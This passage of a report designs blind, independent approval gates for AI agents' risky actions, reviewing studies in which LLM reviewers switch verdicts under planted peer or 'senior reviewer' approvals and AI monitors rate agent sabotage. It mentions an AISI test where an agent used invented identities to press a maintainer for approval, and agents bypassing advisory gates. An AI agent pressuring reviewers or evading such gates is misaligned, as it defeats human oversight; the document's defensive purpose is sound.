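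The 16.8% figure is also an average over very different models. With silent peers present, OLMo-2-7B called every item in the three datasets used for this comparison unsafe, and Gemma-2-9B called nearly every item unsafe. The six peers never got either model to switch to "safe", but a reviewer that rejects almost everything is no use at an approval gate. The other models switched to "safe" about 30% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B did so 95.6% of the time and accounted for about two-thirds of all the switches.

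A further test came closer to a real approval request. In place of the six peers, the message quoted a senior reviewer, described as a department head, who had "reviewed this carefully" and judged the item safe. The next table shows how often this overturned a correct "unsafe" verdict. Its last column puts that rate into the formula for copying, m(c + (1 − c)m), with the running example's miss rate of 0.20 for both reviewers:

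| Second reviewer | Correct "unsafe" verdicts overturned | Harmful migrations that both approve (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.4% | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.8% | 16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.7% | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5% | 9 |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0% | 4 |

So the same visible approval could make the second reviewer worthless or have no effect, depending on the model. A majority vote would not reliably correct for this either. If the models changed their verdicts independently, at least three of the six would switch to "safe" on about 44% of the harmful items that all six had flagged when reviewing alone, leaving fewer than the four votes needed to flag the item.

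The results for pushes towards "unsafe" also matter at a gate, because a panel that rejects every safe migration stops the company's work, and engineers will soon ask to remove it.

Hu and Qu also tested four proprietary OpenAI models on about 40 safe items from each of three datasets. After reading that six peers considered an item unsafe, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its verdict every time and GPT-4o mini did so 78% to 95% of the time, depending on the dataset. GPT-4.1 mini changed 8% to 20% of its verdicts, but the later GPT-5.4 mini changed 12% to 58%, so newer models were not consistently more resistant. This part of the study did not test the effect of peers calling an item "safe", and all four models are now old. An organisation would have to test its own reviewer with both approvals and rejections in the prompt.

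Telling a model to ignore the other reviewers does not reliably undo their influence. An instruction to think independently restored 44% of the verdicts that Qwen2.5-7B had changed, and a reminder that it was accountable restored 28%. Giving each reviewer a separate context removes the other verdicts from its input altogether.

### When agents read each other's reports

Real colleagues share observations as well as verdicts, and the observations might help. Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) tested this on a different task in *POIROT*. Agents that had worked on a failed job voted on which part of the system had caused the failure. Each agent first wrote a report on its own conduct and anything suspicious it had seen. In one condition, it then voted with only its own report. In another, it first read a summary of everyone's reports, which ended with a list of the components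 that more than one agent had flagged.

Reading the summary changed the group's accuracy by an average of −12.9 percentage points over nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. The average comes almost entirely from one benchmark:

| Benchmark | Change in accuracy, three models (points) | Unanimous votes, own report only | Unanimous votes, all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| TradingAgents, a simulated trading firm | −49.0, −49.0, −12.7 | 0–4% | 30–55% |
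| RehabTeam, a simulated rehabilitation clinic | −5.3, −2.0, +1.3 | 10–39% | 62–79% |
| Who&When, 121 varied tasks with short logs | +2.5, +1.7, −3.3 | 23–36% | 57–73% |

None of the changes on the last two benchmarks was statistically significant. But unanimity rose in all nine combinations, whether or not the group became less accurate.

The trading firm's records contained a conspicuous but harmless oddity: one data feed included financial results from after the simulated date. Most agents mentioned it in their reports. When they voted with only their own report, they usually still named the real culprit. After reading the summary, many also accused the analyst who had used the feed, and that analyst received at least as many votes as the culprit. With two of the models, about half of the cases changed from right to wrong and none changed from wrong to right.

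These agents kept their own suspect and added everyone else's, whereas people in an informational cascade abandon their own judgment. A reviewer who can only approve or reject cannot combine answers this way, so the loss of 49 points is a poor guide to what would happen at an approval gate. The agents were also judging work they had taken part in. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues acknowledge that separating the effect of sharing from the effect of the distraction would require a version of the benchmark without the odd data feed.

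The case still shows how a shared list of concerns can mislead. Suppose several reviewers of a migration notice its odd timestamp, but only one notices the faulty condition. A summary that ranks concerns by how many reviewers raised them will put the timestamp first.

Sharing made some agents more accurate individually. On the benchmark with short logs, the proportion of GPT-OSS 120B's votes that were exactly correct rose from 20% to 36%, but the group's accuracy barely changed because the agents tended to be right and wrong together. In the trading firm, letting the agents question each other before voting recovered part of the accuracy lost through sharing for two of the three models, but took four to six times as much computation as voting with only one's own report. In the clinic, it lowered accuracy by a further 13 to 16 points.

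### What a simulation adds

These experiments can't easily separate copying from the other effects of models seeing each other's work. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026) isolates copying in a simulation. One agent proposes an answer to a yes-or-no question, then that agent and three reviewer agents vote, with a coin toss settling ties. Each agent's private judgment is right 90% of the time. On a tenth of the questions, all four share the same judgment, right or wrong, to represent models that make the same errors without seeing each other's work. A reviewer that can see the proposal copies it with probability c.

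Suppose the proposal is wrong. On a tenth of the questions the reviewers are all wrong too. On the rest, each reviewer approves either by copying (c) or by making the same mistake independently (0.1(1 − c)). All three reviewers therefore approve a wrong proposal with probability:

0.1 + 0.9(c + 0.1(1 − c))³

This is 10.1% at c = 0 and 59.6% at c = 0.8. The other results move in the same direction:

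| | c = 0 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority decision is wrong | 3.52% | 9.64% |
| All three reviewers agree with the proposal | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| All three approve a wrong proposal | 10.1% | 59.6% |

One agent alone would be wrong 10% of the time, so at a copying rate of 0.8 the three reviewers prevent almost no errors. Yet their agreement makes the decision look much safer.

Blind voting keeps the error at 3.52% whatever the value of c, but this follows from the simulation's assumptions. When Wang sets copying to zero, blind and visible review make equally many errors, and blinding slightly lowers the net value per task, from 0.874 to 0.871. The simulation also leaves out any benefit of seeing the proposal, since a reviewer who copies learns nothing from it. It can show how much damage a given amount of copying does, but not how much real models copy or whether they also correct each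 other.

Its most practical result is that a log of verdicts may not show whether a reviewer copies the proposer or shares its judgment. Suppose a proposer and a reviewer are each wrong 10% of the time. If they share the same judgment on 80% of questions, judge the rest independently and never copy, they disagree on 3.6% of questions. If all their judgments are independent but the reviewer copies the proposer 80% of the time, they also disagree on 3.6%, and each is still wrong 10% of the time. The two logs would look identical. Hiding the proposal from the reviewer on a random sample of requests would distinguish the two cases, because disagreement on those requests would rise to 18% if the reviewer had been copying and stay at 3.6% if it had not.

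### Debate or a plain vote

Debate may lead models to correct each other, as its supporters expect, but the theory doesn't guarantee it. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes two analyses from 2025. One proves that debate can beat a majority vote under certain conditions. In the other, the agents are alike and update their beliefs by counting their peers' answers, so wrong answers spread as easily as right ones. If each of these agents starts with a 70% chance of being right, the average is still 70% after the debate, while a majority vote of three independent first answers would be right 78% of the time.

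Experimental results are also mixed. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) cites several evaluations in which debate did not reliably beat repeated independent sampling, and a comparison at equal budgets in which the better method depended on the size of the budget. On GPQA, a difficult science test, the method in *HCP-MAD* (2026) scored 54.04% with debate and a weighted vote, against 52.53% with a simple majority vote of independent agents. These percentages fit the 198-question version of the test, on which the difference would be three questions.

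Batra and colleagues found that debate improved on a majority vote of the agents' first answers by about one percentage point in two models and by less in a third. But debate produced unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 points more often than having the agents reconsider alone for the same number of rounds. The extra accuracy may be worth having in a quiz, but the unanimous errors matter more in an approval gate that sends disagreements to someone else, because a harmful action that every reviewer approves gets no further check.

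*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) compared six ways of reducing conformity and found a trade-off. In general, the better a method helped models keep a correct answer under pressure, the less likely they were to accept a correction when they were wrong.

Another approach is to collect independent answers and then combine them. In *AgentCDM*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues had one model read all the answers and decide. Without special training, whether this beat a plain vote depended on the model. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, GLM-4-9B scored 70.6% as the decider, compared with 67.7% for a plain vote, but Mistral-7B scored 50.9%, compared with 59.9%. A decider trained to weigh competing answers beat the plain vote in both cases, scoring 79.6% and 74.3%. However, it was a different model from the ones that had answered, so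 some of the gain may have come from its own knowledge.

*Discuss More, Comment Less* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents the best case for letting reviewers discuss after an initial blind review. Six AI reviewers, all using the same model, comment separately on a research paper, then criticise each other's comments and vote on which to keep. Removing the discussion generally made the revised papers worse, although the size of the effect depended on the system that wrote the papers. However, the reviewers were choosing useful advice for an author, and a bad comment that survives the vote does far less harm than a bad migration run by an AI agent.

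## Running a blind review step by step

A gate can stop reviewers from copying each other by hiding every verdict until all are in. It also has to lock exactly what the reviewers are judging, control what they learn during the review, and ensure that the action that runs is the one they approved, so deleting a colleague's name from the request page is not enough.

### The procedure

For the migration, a blind review could run like this:

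1. Freeze the action. The gate stores the exact script, its parameters and the name of the target database. It then computes a hash, a short string that changes if any character of the input changes. Without this step, the agent could alter the script after approval, and nobody could prove which version the reviewers had read.
2. Choose the reviewers. The gate picks them from a list of eligible people and models, leaving out the agent and whoever gave it the task. Otherwise requesters could approve their own actions or shop around for someone lenient.
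3. Send the evidence. Each reviewer separately receives the same package, marked with the hash. If the packages differ, two approvals may be approvals of two different things.
4. Collect sealed verdicts. Each reviewer submits a verdict and a reason, and can't change either. A reviewer who could still edit a verdict after the reveal could switch to the majority's side. Without reasons, nobody could later tell a considered approval from a reflex.
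5. Close at the deadline. A fail-closed gate treats a missing verdict as a refusal. With no deadline, a requester could keep the request open and press the remaining reviewers until one gives in.
6. Reveal all the verdicts at once. Releasing them one by one would turn the remaining reviews into visible ones.
7. Apply the consensus rule, which the organisation chose before the request arrived. Anyone who picks the rule after seeing the verdicts can pick the result.
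8. Recheck the action, then run it. The program that executes the script hashes it again, compares the two hashes, and confirms that the approval is still valid and unused. Without the recheck, a different script could run, or the right one could run twice.

In step 1, two programs can write the same action with its fields in a different order and get different hashes. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) prevents this by putting the record of the action into a standard form before hashing it. The record includes the type of action, its target and parameters, the requester and the version of the approval policy. A corrected script therefore gets a new hash and needs new verdicts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) applies the same rule to automated tests of code, giving a corrected version a new identity and leaving the verdict on the old version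 unchanged.

Checking the script's hash confirms that the script hasn't changed since approval, but the database may have. If a thousand customers pause their accounts between approval and execution, the same faulty script will delete a thousand more records than the reviewers expected. The recheck should therefore cover the facts the reviewers relied on, such as the number of rows the script would delete, and stop the migration if they have changed by more than a set amount.

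The recheck must also be able to stop the migration. Jarmak distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action still runs. If the agent has its own password to the production database, the whole procedure is advisory because the agent can run the migration despite a rejection.

Step 2 depends on knowing who the reviewers are. In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent used invented identities to press a maintainer for approval, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The attempt failed, but it shows why a gate should accept verdicts only from reviewers it has enrolled and confirmed to be distinct. *TRUST* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI services, selects auditors at random from the available auditors of the right type. Random selection makes it harder to steer a request towards a lenient reviewer, but everyone on the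 list must know enough about the database to judge the script.

### What to hide and what to show

Until a reviewer has sealed a verdict, the gate should not show them the other verdicts, any running tally, the names of those who have already voted, or any automated reviewer's recommendation.

Showing the names of reviewers who have finished can reveal their verdicts. Suppose the gate cancels a request at the first rejection. If a reviewer sees that a colleague has finished and the request is still open, they know the colleague approved it. A blind gate should therefore keep collecting verdicts even when the first one settles the outcome, although this takes more of the reviewers' time.

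An automated recommendation is a verdict too, even if the organisation doesn't count it as one. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, describe software in which one AI model labels what an agent did and a second model checks some of the labels. They warn that a checker that sees the original answer "is not a blind independent assessment", even if the checker is a different model. The same applies to a person who opens a request and sees "AI review: low risk" at the top.

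Every reviewer does need the automated reviewer's factual findings: how many rows the script would delete, how many of them belong to paused accounts, which other systems read from the table, whether a tested backup exists and how long restoring it would take. Without these facts, reviewers would still judge independently, but they would be guessing.

The gate also should not hide the arguments for and against the action. *Towards Selection as Power* (2026) describes a system in which an agent must give arguments for and against each option it proposes, along with the option's risks and uncertainties. The system checks these statements against the source data, shuffles the order of the options, and blocks the output if anything is missing. An agent can still satisfy the rule with a weak objection to its own plan. Schrock trusts the agent less and requires the reviewer's screen to display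 the action from the exact data that the system hashed, never from a separate description. The agent's own explanation appears as plain text of at most 280 characters, labelled as an unverified claim.

Reviewers should not see each other's arguments until all the verdicts are in, because an argument usually reveals the verdict behind it. If a reviewer asks a good question before then, such as whether the condition excludes paused accounts, the gate can send the question and its answer to everyone anonymously. The question hints at a doubt, but that is a small drawback compared with the benefit of all the reviewers knowing the answer.

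### Side channels

A verdict can also reach other reviewers by unintended routes. If the gate posts requests in a team channel, the other reviewers can see the first person's "looks fine" or thumbs-up. Private messages avoid this, but the engineer waiting for the migration may still tell the second reviewer that the first has already approved. Routing all contact about an open request through the gate helps, though software can't stop colleagues from discussing it in person.

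The order of notifications can also reveal a verdict. If the gate notifies a junior engineer only after a senior one has approved, the notification itself reveals the approval, even though the junior engineer's screen shows no verdict. The gate should notify all reviewers at the same time, and the request's status should read "open" until the deadline, however many verdicts have come in.

Verdicts can leak between AI reviewers through stored answers as well as shared conversation histories. To cut costs, software often saves a model's answer and returns it when the same question comes up again. If the gate puts the same question to the same model twice, the second verdict may be a saved copy of the first. Pilditch and colleagues' software keeps separate stores for repeated judgements.

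Reviewers can still influence each other when they vote simultaneously. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS, 2013) reports a study of a panel that advises the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on heart devices. When votes were not unanimous, members assigned to speak later were more likely to end up in the minority, whether the panel voted sequentially or simultaneously. One explanation is that early speakers shape the majority during the discussion. Another is that members with unusual specialties tended to speak later, in which case the order itself may have had no effect.

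### Commit and reveal

The simplest way to seal verdicts is usually to have the gate's own software withhold them until the deadline. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, accepts this method. But reviewers must then trust whoever runs the software, who could read the early verdicts, pass them on or change them.

A commit-and-reveal scheme removes part of that trust. In the version in *TRUST*, each reviewer chooses a verdict and a long random number, called a salt, joins the two, and publishes only the hash of the result as a commitment. After the commitment deadline, the reviewers publish their verdicts and salts, and anyone can recompute the hashes to confirm that nobody changed their verdict.

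The salt is essential because there are only two possible verdicts. Without it, a colleague could hash "approve" and "reject" and see which result matched the commitment. With a random 128-bit salt, there are far too many combinations to try.

In the formula given in *TRUST*, the hash covers only the verdict and the salt. A lazy reviewer could therefore copy a colleague's commitment, wait for the colleague to reveal, and then submit the same verdict and salt. Adding the reviewer's identity to the hash input prevents this, because the copied commitment would not match the copier's identity. Adding the hash of the action also stops anyone from reusing a commitment on a different request.

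A reviewer can also commit a vote and then refuse to reveal it after seeing how the others voted. *TRUST* discourages this by taking the reviewer's deposit. At a fail-closed gate, a missing reveal blocks the action, even one that would have been approved, so a reviewer can't get a rejected action approved by withholding a vote. Wrongly blocking an action is safer than wrongly approving one, although a reviewer could abuse this rule to obstruct a colleague's work.

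The scheme proves that reviewers fixed their verdicts before the official reveal, but two reviewers can still tell each other their verdicts before committing. *TRUST* therefore goes too far in stating that the scheme ensures independent votes. *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), which uses the same technique for scores given to AI models, more cautiously aims to "limit copying" and leaves the accuracy of the scores to other checks. The scheme probably adds little for a company whose reviewers already trust its approval software. It is more useful when the reviewers work for different organisations.

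After the reveal, someone has to decide who may see the individual verdicts. *Deliberative Curation* notes that publishing them helps auditors but exposes reviewers to retaliation and social pressure. The FDA's advisory committees publish every member's name and vote because the agency wants to know which expert holds which opinion. An approval gate could show named verdicts to auditors and fellow reviewers, and show the requester only the result and the reasons.

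### Discussion before a simultaneous vote

Reviewers who never talk may each miss something that another knows. The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) recommends that committees discuss the topic thoroughly, then vote simultaneously on a clearly worded question by a show of hands, cards or written ballots. Members may not discuss the question during the vote, partly because a remark could change the question's meaning for those who have not yet voted. They can explain their votes afterwards, and the chair may call a new vote on a reworded question.

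The committees had previously voted one after another. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* compares the two methods using transcripts of 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016. After the switch to simultaneous voting in 2007, the share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26%. Most of the fall was associated with a change in the discussions, so an end to copying earlier votes may explain only part of it. The discussions covered a wider range of topics, and members asked each other a larger share of the questions and divided the speaking time more equally. The paper's explanation is that members who can't see others' votes before casting their own have more reason to find out beforehand what the others know.

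Drugs that the committees recommended under simultaneous voting were also less likely to be withdrawn later or to need the FDA's most serious safety warning. But the study compares two periods, and Congress changed the FDA's drug-safety powers in 2007, so the voting method may not explain the whole difference. The finding still suggests that a blind gate should let reviewers ask questions as well as approve or reject.

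### Discussion after the verdicts are sealed

If reviewers discuss the action before anyone has given a verdict, the first confident speaker may set the direction. Estimate-talk-estimate methods, such as the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), avoid this by collecting private answers before and after the discussion. In the workshops described in *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, experts answer alone and then see a chart of everyone's answers without names, which reduces the influence of senior people. They then discuss the differences and answer again in private.

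The older Delphi method replaces the conversation with written feedback. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which uses AI models as the experts, a mediator returns summary statistics and the main arguments on each side, without saying who made them. *Beyond Final Outcomes* (2026) also instructs an AI moderator to keep minority views and not to call the majority correct. Summary statistics still show which way the panel leans, so an approval gate might do better to return the arguments without the statistics.

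Sealing the first verdicts has a further advantage, which a model by Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, helps to explain. An AI agent that privately disagrees with the majority either says so or withholds its dissent and states the majority's answer. Let w be the probability that it withholds, and a the probability that it then also adopts the majority's answer privately. Let γ be the net rate of correction, meaning how much more often visible dissent moves an agent from wrong to right than from right to wrong. If nearly everyone starts out wrong, each round of discussion multiplies the share of agents who are right by:

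1 − wa + (1 − w)γ

The correct minority shrinks when dissent is withheld and grows when it is voiced, so it grows overall only if w is below γ ÷ (γ + a). With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, that threshold is about 0.55. The minority grows by 27% a round at w = 0.3 and shrinks by 17% a round at w = 0.7.

In tests with nine language models, discussion did help less the further withholding rose above the threshold. When Mansuri and colleagues forced agents to withhold every time, the benefit almost disappeared. Forcing them never to withhold increased the benefit in only one of four models, because the other three already said in public what they answered in private. The formula assumes a large group in which each agent sees at least three others, so the threshold doesn't apply to a gate with two or three reviewers. But the mechanism is still relevant, because sealed verdicts put every objection on record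 before anyone knows which side has the majority, so others can see if an objector later backs down.

The benefit of discussion is less certain. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) tested it on a task similar to approving an agent's actions. Three small models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, read records of an AI agent's work and rated how suspicious its behaviour was, from 0 to 10. They first rated each record alone, then exchanged short messages until they agreed on a rating, and finally gave another rating in private. Of the 50 records, 25 contained sabotage. For 19 of those 25, the agreed rating was closer to the truth than the average of the models' initial ratings.

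Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues conclude that models detect sabotage better when they talk to each other. But the improvement may be smaller than it looks for a gate, which has to turn each rating into approve or reject. No harmless record had an average independent rating above 2.7, so an organisation could have rejected every record with an average above 3, without any discussion between models, and blocked nothing harmless in this sample. Higher ratings for sabotage help only if they lift some cases over the threshold, and the comparison does not measure whether they do.

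Of the 447 private ratings given after the discussion, 417 exactly matched the agreed number, so they were hardly separate opinions. Three approvals given after a discussion should therefore count for much less than three sealed ones, and the log should keep both sets.

The same team also asked the models to count disks in a jar, judge research papers and forecast football matches, and discussion improved on the average each time. The team tried groups of three copies of one model in two of the tasks, and those groups gained nothing. The best single model beat the mixed group in three of the four tasks, but it was not always the same model, so an organisation could not simply have picked it in advance.

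Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, found a similar pattern with larger models and 202 forecasting questions. Each model made a forecast, read the other two forecasts with their reasoning, and revised its own. When three different models had the same background information, the error fell by about 4%. The improvement was about as large when each model had different information, but could have been due to chance. Copies of one model did slightly worse after reading each other's forecasts, though this could also have been chance. The 4% improvement is uncertain too, because its p-value of 0.017 is above the stricter 0.0125 limit usual for four comparisons.

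Discussion between different models may therefore bring a modest gain, but discussion between copies of one model probably brings none. Discussion also takes time, so it makes sense to use it only when the reviewers disagree. In the running example, two blind reviewers disagree on 973 of 10,000 requests. The drawback is that the 4 harmful migrations both reviewers approve would go ahead without discussion.

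### EP-QUORUM

*Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) turns several steps of the procedure into a proposed technical specification for how a system can verify that multiple people have approved one exact action. The document is an individual Internet-Draft from September 2026. Anyone can submit such a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's standards, and the IETF has not endorsed this one.

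Each approver signs with a key held on their own device, which first checks a fingerprint or PIN. The signature covers the hash of the action, so nobody can attach it to a different script. A policy lists the eligible approvers, their roles and the number of approvals required. By default, no person can fill two places on the list. A device key can never fill two places, even if it is registered under two names. The agent or person that proposed the action cannot approve it. Just before the action runs, the executing system repeats all the checks and refuses to run it if any fail.

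The policy can use one of two modes. In threshold mode, any approvers on the list can sign, in any order, until there are enough signatures. In ordered mode, they must sign in the order of the list.

All the signatures must fall within a window that starts with the first signature and lasts 900 seconds (15 minutes) unless the policy sets another length. The window limits how long an attacker who has obtained some of the approvals has to get the rest. But if one reviewer signs the migration after a minute, a colleague who wants half an hour to read the script will be too late, so a blind gate for complicated actions would need a longer window. The signing times come only from the signed records, and someone could backdate them, so the executing system also needs its own expiry check.

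Approvers can sign an approval or a denial, and a denied authorization can never become an approved one. This protects reviewers from a requester who keeps asking them to reconsider, but it also prevents a reviewer who changes their mind during discussion from switching a denial to an approval. A gate that allows discussion could treat the sealed verdicts as preliminary and collect the formal signatures afterwards, or it could start a new request.

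The signatures don't show that anyone read the script, and they don't prevent collusion, as Schrock acknowledges. The draft recommends recording when each approver opened the request and when they signed it, because signing within seconds of opening it suggests that the approver didn't properly review it.

### Should later approvers see earlier decisions?

EP-QUORUM's advice for high-value actions in ordered mode conflicts with blind review. Schrock recommends showing each later approver the earlier decisions, to create "a chain of informed approvals rather than parallel ones". The concern is that whoever controls the approval software could give approvers different information about the same action. They could tell the first reviewer of the migration that there is a fresh backup, and the second that the database is only a test copy. Both might approve, and both signatures would be valid.

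This is a weakness of keeping reviewers apart, but showing the second reviewer the first one's decision is a poor remedy. Seeing that a colleague approved doesn't show what the colleague was told. Dishonest software could also misreport the decision, unless the second reviewer's own device checks the colleague's signature. Seeing an approval encourages the second reviewer to copy it. If that happens half the time, the number of harmful migrations that both reviewers approve triples. Schrock cites no experiment that weighs this harm against the benefit.

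Comparing the evidence itself works better. Each sealed verdict can include a hash of the whole package the reviewer received, and the executing system can refuse to run the migration if the hashes differ. This reveals whether reviewers received different evidence without showing anyone a verdict, and it fits Schrock's advice that the verifying system should flag differences between what the approvers signed. Malicious software could still display something other than the package it hashed. For the largest actions, Schrock's companion draft therefore requires the main details to appear on a second screen that the operator of the approval software doesn't control. The same safeguard can be used in blind review.

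In the stricter version of ordered mode, each approver signs a hash of the previous approver's completed signature. This version can't be blinded, even if the screen hides earlier decisions. A denial ends the process, so a second approver who is asked to sign knows that the first one approved. Threshold mode can be blinded, but the organisation has to add this itself by withholding the signatures until all of them are in.

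A better argument for showing earlier decisions is that approvers sometimes have different jobs. Schrock's example policy lists a programme officer, an authorising official and an inspector general. An official who takes responsibility for a payment may need to know what the programme officer concluded and why, and would make a worse decision without that information.

A review can meet the two aims in sequence. Several reviewers first judge the migration blind, on identical evidence, and the gate reveals their verdicts and reasons together. The responsible official then reads everything and signs last. This signature shouldn't count as another independent check, because the official may just follow the reviewers. But if the official can block migrations the reviewers approved and can't overrule their rejections, this last step lets through no more harmful migrations than the blind review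 alone, even if the official always copies the reviewers.

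## Rules for turning several verdicts into one decision

Once the gate reveals the verdicts on the migration, a consensus rule turns them into a decision. If two reviewers approve and one rejects, the script may run, stay blocked or go to someone else, depending on the rule. The rule sets the balance between misses and false blocks. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, that balance can be calculated from their error rates.

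### The rules in use

| Rule | The gate approves when |
|---|---|
| Any-one | at least one reviewer approves |
| Majority | more than half of the reviewers approve |
| k-of-n | at least k of the n reviewers approve |
| Unanimity | all n reviewers approve |
| Veto | enough reviewers approve and nobody with a veto rejects |
| Role quota | enough reviewers approve, and they include enough different kinds of reviewer |
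| Weighted vote | the weights of the reviewers who approve add up to a set total |

Any-one, majority and unanimity are all k-of-n rules, as Prifti, De Meo and Provetti (2026) point out in *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes*. In their language for describing how people and AI agents share software work, k is 1 for any-one, ⌊n/2⌋ + 1 for a majority, and n for unanimity. Majority and unanimity are therefore the same rule when there are two reviewers.

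Role quotas, which require approvals from different kinds of reviewer, are common in proposals for AI reviewers. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a prototype in which seven automated evaluators from five classes check changes to a cloud system. The classes include policy checkers, simulators and an adapter that brings in a human. A low-risk change needs three approvals from at least two classes, and a high-risk change needs four approvals from at least three classes.

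Two rules that look equivalent can differ when a verdict is missing. With three reviewers, "approve if two approve" and "approve unless two reject" give the same result if everyone answers. If one reviewer doesn't answer and the other two disagree, the first rule blocks the action and the second allows it. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) describes a panel of AI judges that sometimes returned no usable answer. Treating those missing answers as votes of "invalid" reduced accuracy, because few of the outputs were invalid. A fail-closed gate should still count approvals, despite the lower accuracy.

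### Misses and false blocks under a k-of-n rule

Suppose the migration is harmful. Each reviewer approves it with probability m, independently of the others, so the probability that a particular group of j reviewers approves and the rest reject is mʲ(1 − m)ⁿ⁻ʲ. There are C(n, j) such groups, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n. The gate makes a mistake if k or more approve, so its miss rate is:

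Σ C(n, j) mʲ(1 − m)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n

If the migration is safe, each reviewer rejects it with probability f. The gate blocks it when fewer than k approve, which means that at least n − k + 1 reject. Its false-block rate is:

Σ C(n, j) fʲ(1 − f)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = n − k + 1 to n

For 2-of-3 with m = 0.20, the miss rate is 3 × 0.20² × 0.80 + 0.20³, or 10.4%. The running example's 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, give these results:

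| Rule | Harmful migrations approved | Safe migrations blocked | Safe migrations blocked (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 5% | 495 |
| 2-of-2 | 4% | 9.8% | 965 |
| 1-of-3 | 48.8% | 0.01% | 1 |
| 2-of-3 | 10.4% | 0.7% | 72 |
| 3-of-3 | 0.8% | 14.3% | 1,412 |
| 4-of-5 | 0.7% | 2.3% | 224 |

The any-one rule lets through more than twice as many harmful migrations as a single reviewer. Few organisations would choose it for high-risk actions, but they can end up with it by accident. If any one of three administrators can approve a request, and an engineer can ask another after one refuses, the approval rule is 1-of-3.

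A 2-of-3 rule produces fewer misses and fewer false blocks than a single reviewer. A 4-of-5 rule produces fewer misses than 3-of-3 and far fewer false blocks. An organisation that wants few misses may therefore do better to add reviewers and allow one dissent than to require unanimity in a small panel, if it has the capacity for two more reviews per request.

The low miss rates depend on the judges being independent, which they aren't in real panels. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a majority vote of nine AI judges was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right about 94% of the time.

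### What each vote pattern means

The same numbers show how likely an action is to be harmful once the votes are in. Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, here the chance of harm divided by the chance of safety. Before anyone looks at the migration, the odds are 1 to 99. Each verdict multiplies them by the probability of that verdict on a harmful migration, divided by its probability on a safe one:

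- An approval multiplies the odds by m/(1 − f) = 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21.
- A rejection multiplies them by (1 − m)/f = 0.80/0.05 = 16.

With three reviewers, the 10,000 requests divide up as follows:

| Approvals–rejections | Harmful | Safe | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 0.8 | 8,488 | 0.01% |
| 2–1 | 9.6 | 1,340 | 0.7% |
| 1–2 | 38.4 | 71 | 35% |
| 0–3 | 51.2 | 1 | 98% |

A 2–1 vote to approve lowers the chance of harm only from 1% to 0.7%. One rejection is nearly as strong evidence as two approvals, because these reviewers seldom reject a safe migration but quite often approve a harmful one. Reading 2–1 as "the reviewers approved it" therefore overstates the evidence. However, a migration that two of three reviewers reject is still more likely to be safe than harmful.

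*Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, by Piccione and Rubinstein, finds that people tend not to recognise two weak signs of a rare event as strong evidence when taken together. For the migration, one rejection raises the chance of harm from 1% to 14%, and two raise it to 72%. Because a single rejection is usually a false alarm, a manager who sees two might well guess that the chance is close to 14%.

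The percentages also depend on how common harmful requests are. If 10% of migrations were harmful, a 2–1 vote would leave a 7% chance of harm. If an organisation starts sending only unusual requests to the gate, the chance of harm for every vote pattern changes, even if the reviewers are as good as before.

### Choosing k from the costs

Let L be the harm done by one miss, measured in false blocks. Approving a migration costs L if it is harmful, and blocking it costs 1 if it is safe, so the gate should approve whenever the odds of harm are below 1/L. For three reviewers this gives:

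| One miss is as bad as | Best rule |
|---|---|
| fewer than 1.8 false blocks | 1-of-3 |
| 1.8 to 140 false blocks | 2-of-3 |
| 140 to 10,600 false blocks | 3-of-3 |
| more than 10,600 false blocks | block even after three approvals |

The boundaries follow from the vote patterns. Moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-3 blocks actions approved 2–1, which prevents 9.6 misses but adds 1,340 false blocks, about 140 per miss prevented. 2-of-3 is the right rule at L = 25, the ratio at which a single reviewer's misses and false blocks do equal total harm.

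In general, the best k is the smallest whole number that is at least:

[ln(L × prior odds of harm) + n ln((1 − m)/f)] ÷ [ln((1 − m)/f) + ln((1 − f)/m)]

If the best k is above n, the gate should not approve at all. Because the denominator here is ln 76, the best k rises by one only when L, or the prior odds of harm, rises 76-fold. A rough estimate of L is therefore enough in this example. Nobody can say whether deleting live customer records is 30 or 60 times as bad as an hour's delay, but 2-of-3 is best in either case.

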